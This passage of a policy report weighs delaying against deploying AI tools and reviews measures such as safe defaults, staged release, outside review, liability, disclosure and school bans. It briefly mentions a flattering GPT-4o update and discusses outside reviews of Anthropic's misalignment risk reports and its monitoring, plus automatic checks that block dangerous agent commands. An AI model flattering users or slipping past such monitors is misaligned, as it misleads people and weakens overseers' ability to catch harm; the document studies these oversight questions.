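A regulator can enforce a cap on a tool's users only if it can find out how many there are. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count its users and report the figure, but nobody can count the private copies of a downloadable agent, as attempts to measure OpenClaw's use showed. The number of users is also a poor measure of danger, so a cap on users alone could restrict the wrong product.

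An adaptive cap also requires a regulator that can collect and interpret evidence before a crisis. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build this capacity early, because it may be too late for a proportionate response once the risks are unmistakable. Building it preserves a government's options without delaying any product.

**Rivals abroad.** These models have a single regulator, but a country that slows its own developers may only send users elsewhere. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many AI models, Chinese models with downloadable weights grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of use among the top models in 2026. The share among all AI users is probably lower, because developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily. Where switching is that easy, one country's delay changes who supplies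 the tool more than whether people use it. Companies in different countries then face much the same problem as the two companies that each ship early because the other might.

Competition between governments also complicates the decision. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes how countries and companies can use different regulatory tools to protect their own interests. But a country that waits can learn from the harms that appear in countries that adopt earlier. Gans notes that this gives each country a reason to leave the experiments to others, so the world may end up with too few.

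**The benefits of not waiting.** Delay can harm people as well as reduce output. A health service that could run the AI-supported breast screening from the Swedish trial but postpones it will find some cancers later. Rules can also discourage companies from developing products that would otherwise exist. Gans cites research in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Liability and approval in advance both have this effect, so it does not settle which of the two is better.

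However, Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society is indifferent to risk, so it treats a small chance of catastrophe like a certain loss of the same average size. Most people would accept a somewhat larger certain loss to avoid that chance, which would justify a longer wait than the formula gives.

### Conditions for waiting and for use

Taken together, the models and their weaknesses suggest what someone deciding about a particular tool should find out.

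| What to find out | Waiting is better if | Use is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Can people stop, and undo the harm? | Stopping is costly or the harm is permanent | They can stop quickly and repair the damage |
| How would they discover a problem? | Tests or time would reveal it without wide use | Only real use would reveal it, and someone is watching |
| Would the answer change the decision? | A bad result would lead them to refuse the tool | They would use it whatever the result |
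| Who bears the harm? | Mostly people who had no say | Mostly the users, who understand the risk |
| What does delay cost? | The present method works nearly as well | People lose a large benefit that they can't recover later |
| What will others do? | They will wait too, or their experience will be informative | They will supply the same tool with fewer precautions |

These conditions can conflict. The hardest case is a permanent harm that only real use can reveal, because waiting provides no information about it and full use risks too much. Gans's model and the speed limit both support starting small in that case and expanding only if the results are good. This works if the harm stays roughly in proportion to the number of users. But if a single user could spread the harm to everyone, as with a self-copying attack on software, even a small trial could cause widespread, permanent damage.

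A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back or count the copies. It can instead offer the model from its own servers first, where it can observe problems and withdraw access, and publish the weights later. Users get most of the benefit during the wait, though researchers who need to examine or modify the model do not. If rivals have already published equally capable models, waiting offers very little protection. Otherwise, the developer loses some early users but gets evidence while it can still act on it.

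## Which measures make deployment more careful?

Employers, developers and governments have tried several ways to make AI deployment more careful, but researchers have evaluated very few of them. Some of the best evidence comes from other fields, such as carbon reporting and account security, and may not carry over to AI. A measure also has to address the cause of the carelessness. For example, a clearer warning will do little if a worker already knows the risk and expects clients to bear most of it.

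### Approved tools and safe defaults

Employers can reduce unapproved use by offering staff an approved tool that is just as good. In the earlier example, an unapproved tool saved a worker $20 of time a day and caused $50 of expected harm, of which the worker bore $1. Suppose the employer offers a tool that is a tenth as likely to leak data but saves only $15. The worker gains $14.90 a day from the approved tool and $19 from the unapproved one, so they have no selfish reason to switch. If the employer made the approved tool worth a little over $4 a day more to the worker, the worker would switch, and the expected harm would fall from $50 to $5 a day.

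There seem to be no published figures comparing unapproved use before and after an employer provides an approved AI tool. An employer could measure the effect by giving the tool to half its departments a few months early and comparing the two groups' traffic to outside AI services, though this would miss use on personal phones.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a marketing article for Anthropic about three companies that use Claude Code's automatic checks, provides the closest evidence. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving prompts, but the company considered switching them off too dangerous. One engineer had started building a substitute, which approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, but he abandoned it when Anthropic released its version. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto preferred the automatic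 check to both approving prompts and skipping permissions altogether.

These accounts suggest that people will readily accept a safeguard that also saves them effort. But Anthropic chose the customers, and their stories don't show how often the check replaced something less safe. A team at Gusto found a blocked action in roughly 10% of its session transcripts but didn't establish how many of those actions were dangerous.

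The evidence for safe defaults is better in account security. In 2021 Google switched on two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, for more than 150 million people who could have turned it on themselves. It later reported that the number of those accounts being compromised had fallen by half. Google did not choose the accounts at random, but the fall is large, and users had to do almost nothing.

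An easier safeguard can also encourage riskier work. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check missed about an eighth as many dangerous commands as human testers did. If developers then let agents attempt more than eight times as many, more would get through than before. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, though that doesn't mean it attempts nine times as many dangerous commands. Some users have kept stricter rules for sensitive work. One Gusto engineer still checks each action by hand when Claude works on live systems, and an engineer at the health-technology company Garner Health does not let Claude send messages to other people without approval.

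### Staged release and sandboxes

A staged release starts with a few users, so that a developer can learn about harms before they affect many people. Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000. A developer that starts with 3,000 users should expect about three cases, and has a 95% chance of at least one. If the developer released the product to a million people at once, the fault would harm about 1,000 of them.

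Staged release helps only if someone is looking for the right problem. OpenAI tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group first, but the users liked it, so the trial didn't expose the flattery as a problem. Staging also does little to relieve competitive pressure, since a developer that fears a rival can cut the early stages short.

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages. It published a small version in February and then larger ones, while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. They found no strong evidence of misuse, and OpenAI published the full model in November. By then, two students had released their own model of the same size. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, or whether releasing the full model at once would have caused much.

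In a *regulatory sandbox*, a regulator lets companies try new products under its supervision, sometimes with looser rules. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements and elsewhere later found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This helped the companies, but it doesn't show that their customers were any safer.

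The EU AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies experiment with AI systems under an agreed plan. A company that follows its plan in good faith avoids fines, but it must still compensate anyone it harms, which gives it a reason to be careful.

*Agile AI governance*, by Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, recommends sandboxes, pilots and continuous monitoring. It states that organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer delays in deployment, but cites no study. Banifatemi is an executive at Cognizant, whose monitoring product the article uses as an example. There appears to be no evaluation showing that a sandbox has reduced harm from AI. A regulator with more applicants than places could test this by admitting some by lottery and comparing how many complaints and incidents each group had later. Close supervision takes up officials' time, so a sandbox can probably handle only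 a small share of new products.

### Outside review of developers

A developer gains from concluding that its own model is safe, so it helps to have an outside reviewer check the developer's reasoning. Several reviews by METR in 2026 show how much such checks can achieve.

In February Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about the model's use and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but its own tests and other later information supported the conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review.

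Anthropic's next report, in August, covered the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm because of misalignment. The company rated this risk as low, up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

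If the risk is low mainly because Anthropic's models have limited capabilities, the reassurance will weaken as they improve. The review also shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to redact or veto their review but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes. METR's staff had much more access for their work in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

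Greater access left the public with less to check. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's companion assessment, saying that the missing details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that material is missing but have to trust METR about what it contains.

Other developers have accepted some outside review. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

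SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models and acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people who work at those companies. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

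METR's criticisms are some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. But METR has no power to stop a release, so SE Gyges is right that its role is very different from a bank supervisor's. The reviews show that outsiders can find errors and weak arguments, but nobody has shown that the reviews reduce harm. That would require evidence that a developer delayed or changed a product because of them. The reviews are also slow, since METR's November review appeared almost 12 weeks after Anthropic's August report and covered the models that the company had in mid-July.

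### Liability and insurance

Liability makes whoever deploys a tool pay for the harm it does to others, which gives them a reason to deploy it carefully. This works only if victims can trace enough of the harm to the right company.

In the United States, people harmed by AI rely mostly on state law, which often leaves it unclear whether software is a product whose maker is liable for defects. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case left much of the question open.

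The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers have to pay for some kinds of harm from a defect even if they were not careless, and a court can presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal files. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would need to rely on another law, as would a client whose letter leaks from a mailbox. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make some AI lawsuits easier but withdrew them in 2025.

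Insurance could make the benefit of caution easier to see. If an insurer charges a company $10,000 a year less for restricting what its AI agents can access, the company saves that money even if it would never have had a leak. The insurer also has a reason to find out which precautions work.

Some insurers have chosen to avoid the risk instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has since January 2026 offered optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some other kinds of policy, which would apply to almost any use of AI. AI is hard to insure partly because one fault in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. But in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering specialist policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for certain losses when an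 AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses each tool before covering it.

An insurance exclusion can make a company more careful, because the company would have to pay for any excluded harm itself. But if the harm bankrupts the company, the victims may get nothing.

There appears to be no study of whether liability or insurance has made AI deployment safer. Evidence from other fields is mixed. The economist James Chelius found that the workers' compensation laws Ogburn described reduced deaths from machinery, but Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose under them. Fishback's explanation was that miners had less reason to avoid accidents once they could expect compensation, and mine owners could not easily supervise them. An employer that can't see how its staff use AI might likewise pay for their mistakes without being able to prevent them. Liability can also discourage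 useful products, as the research Gans cites on medical implants shows.

### Required disclosure

If companies have to publish their risks, customers and investors can favour the careful ones. The best-studied comparable rule is a British one on greenhouse gases. Since October 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a major stock exchange have had to publish their total emissions in their annual reports, though the rule does not require them to emit less.

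Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared the European plants of UK companies subject to a carbon disclosure rule with those of listed companies from other European countries. After the rule began, the UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions per pound of sales fell by about 10%, and their gross profit margins did not change significantly.

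The size of the effect is surprising because much of the information was already public. The EU published emissions for each plant, and more than two-thirds of the UK companies took part in a voluntary reporting scheme. The rule mostly put each company's total where investors would see it. Downar and colleagues think this put companies under pressure to lower a total that made them look bad.

The study is fairly strong because it used verified figures from individual plants, not companies' own claims. But the UK introduced other environmental reporting duties at the same time, and the data did not cover plants outside Europe.

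UK companies required to report their carbon emissions may have moved some of them to suppliers, according to *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (Deng, Hung and Wang, 2024). The study compared 321 UK companies with 522 others from 2008 to 2018. The UK companies' reported emissions fell, but emissions from making the goods and services they bought, which they did not have to report, rose by an estimated 4.3% relative to the other companies. Their total emissions changed little.

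A small percentage rise in suppliers' emissions can cancel a larger percentage cut in the company's own. Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes and its suppliers emit about 186 tonnes on its behalf. If the company cuts its emissions by 8% and its suppliers' emissions rise by 4.3%, both changes are about 8 tonnes.

The estimates for suppliers are rough because few companies published such figures, so Deng and colleagues also checked suppliers' direct emissions. These rose at foreign suppliers of the UK companies but fell at British suppliers, which had to report their own. An earlier study of the same rule found no change in supply-chain emissions, so the rule's effect on them remains uncertain. The evidence that companies improve the number they have to publish is much stronger than the evidence that the rule reduced total emissions.

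Saeri and colleagues use the 8% result to argue for standard reports on AI risk. They want companies to report on a common set of risks, plus those that matter most in their sector, and to name the precautions they take against each. An international framework for reporting on AI already exists, but it is voluntary and nobody verifies what companies write.

AI risk is much harder to report than carbon emissions. An auditor can check fuel bills and calculate tonnes, but bias and misalignment have no agreed unit. A company could therefore improve its description of a risk without reducing the risk. A bank could also outsource decisions to a vendor and leave the vendor's model out of its report, much as a company can move emissions to a supplier.

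Accidents may be a closer comparison because people can count them. Downar and colleagues cite research that found American mines became safer after a law required their owners to include safety violations and accidents in financial reports. But a mine accident is harder to hide than a data leak, and a company that has to report only the leaks it finds has a reason not to look for them.

Disclosure can reveal failures that outsiders could not have found. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that for about eleven months it had run some conversations with contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap ended in April, about four months before the public learned of it. No study has yet tested whether requiring disclosure makes companies deploy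 AI more carefully.

### Bans and pauses

A ban applies to everyone at once, so it removes the pressure to adopt a tool before anyone knows its effects. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI within hours of each other.

*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) describes the city's one-year moratorium on AI in classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, and the moratorium has exceptions for students with disabilities, students learning English and some career courses. The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade.

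The city is also running five pilots for up to 50,000 high school students, in no more than five classes per school. Students may use one of the tools, the reading program Quill, for at most 15 minutes a week. That comes to about nine hours over a 36-week school year, which limits any harm but may be too little to measurably affect learning. A group of students, parents, teachers and experts will study the moratorium and the pilots, then recommend what to do next.

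Waiting makes sense here because the city expects to learn something from the pilots that could change its decision. But the announcement does not mention a comparison group. If the most enthusiastic teachers volunteer, their students might do better than others even without AI. Choosing the classes by lottery would give more reliable results.

The Los Angeles moratorium covers students of all ages but applies to AI on school devices, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). It lasts for the 2026–27 school year. In Chicago, school board candidates were lining up to sign a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

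Enforcement may be harder than the announcements suggest. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) explains that generative AI is very difficult to keep out of schools when companies are building it into so many ordinary digital tools. Students may also have their own phones and computers at home. There seems to be no published evidence yet on how many students in either city comply.

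The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks increased. Programmers are better at getting around blocks than most young children, but many teenagers could probably do it too.

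Bans also prevent good uses. Axios describes research in which some AI tutors improved learning, while AI help with essays was linked to weaker critical thinking. A temporary ban limits the loss for the school system, which can introduce a useful tutor a year later, but a student who needed that tutor in eighth grade will have moved on by then.

### The measures compared

The ratings in this table are for evidence that a measure makes people more careful or reduces harm, not for how promising it is.

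| Measure | Cause it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Unapproved tools are more useful or easier to get | No before-and-after evaluation |
| Safe defaults | People put off precautions that take effort | Moderate, mostly from account security and one company's test |
| Staged release | Some harms appear only in real use | Weak, from individual cases |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Companies and regulators lack experience with a product | No evaluation of harm |
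| Outside review | Developers judge their own products | Good for finding errors, but no evaluation of harm |
| Liability and insurance | Other people bear the harm | Mixed in other fields, with no evaluation for AI |
| Required disclosure | Outsiders can't tell which companies are careful | Fairly strong for the carbon figures companies must report, with no evaluation for AI |
| Bans and pauses | Pressure to adopt before the effects are known | Weak, with no evaluation of the school bans |
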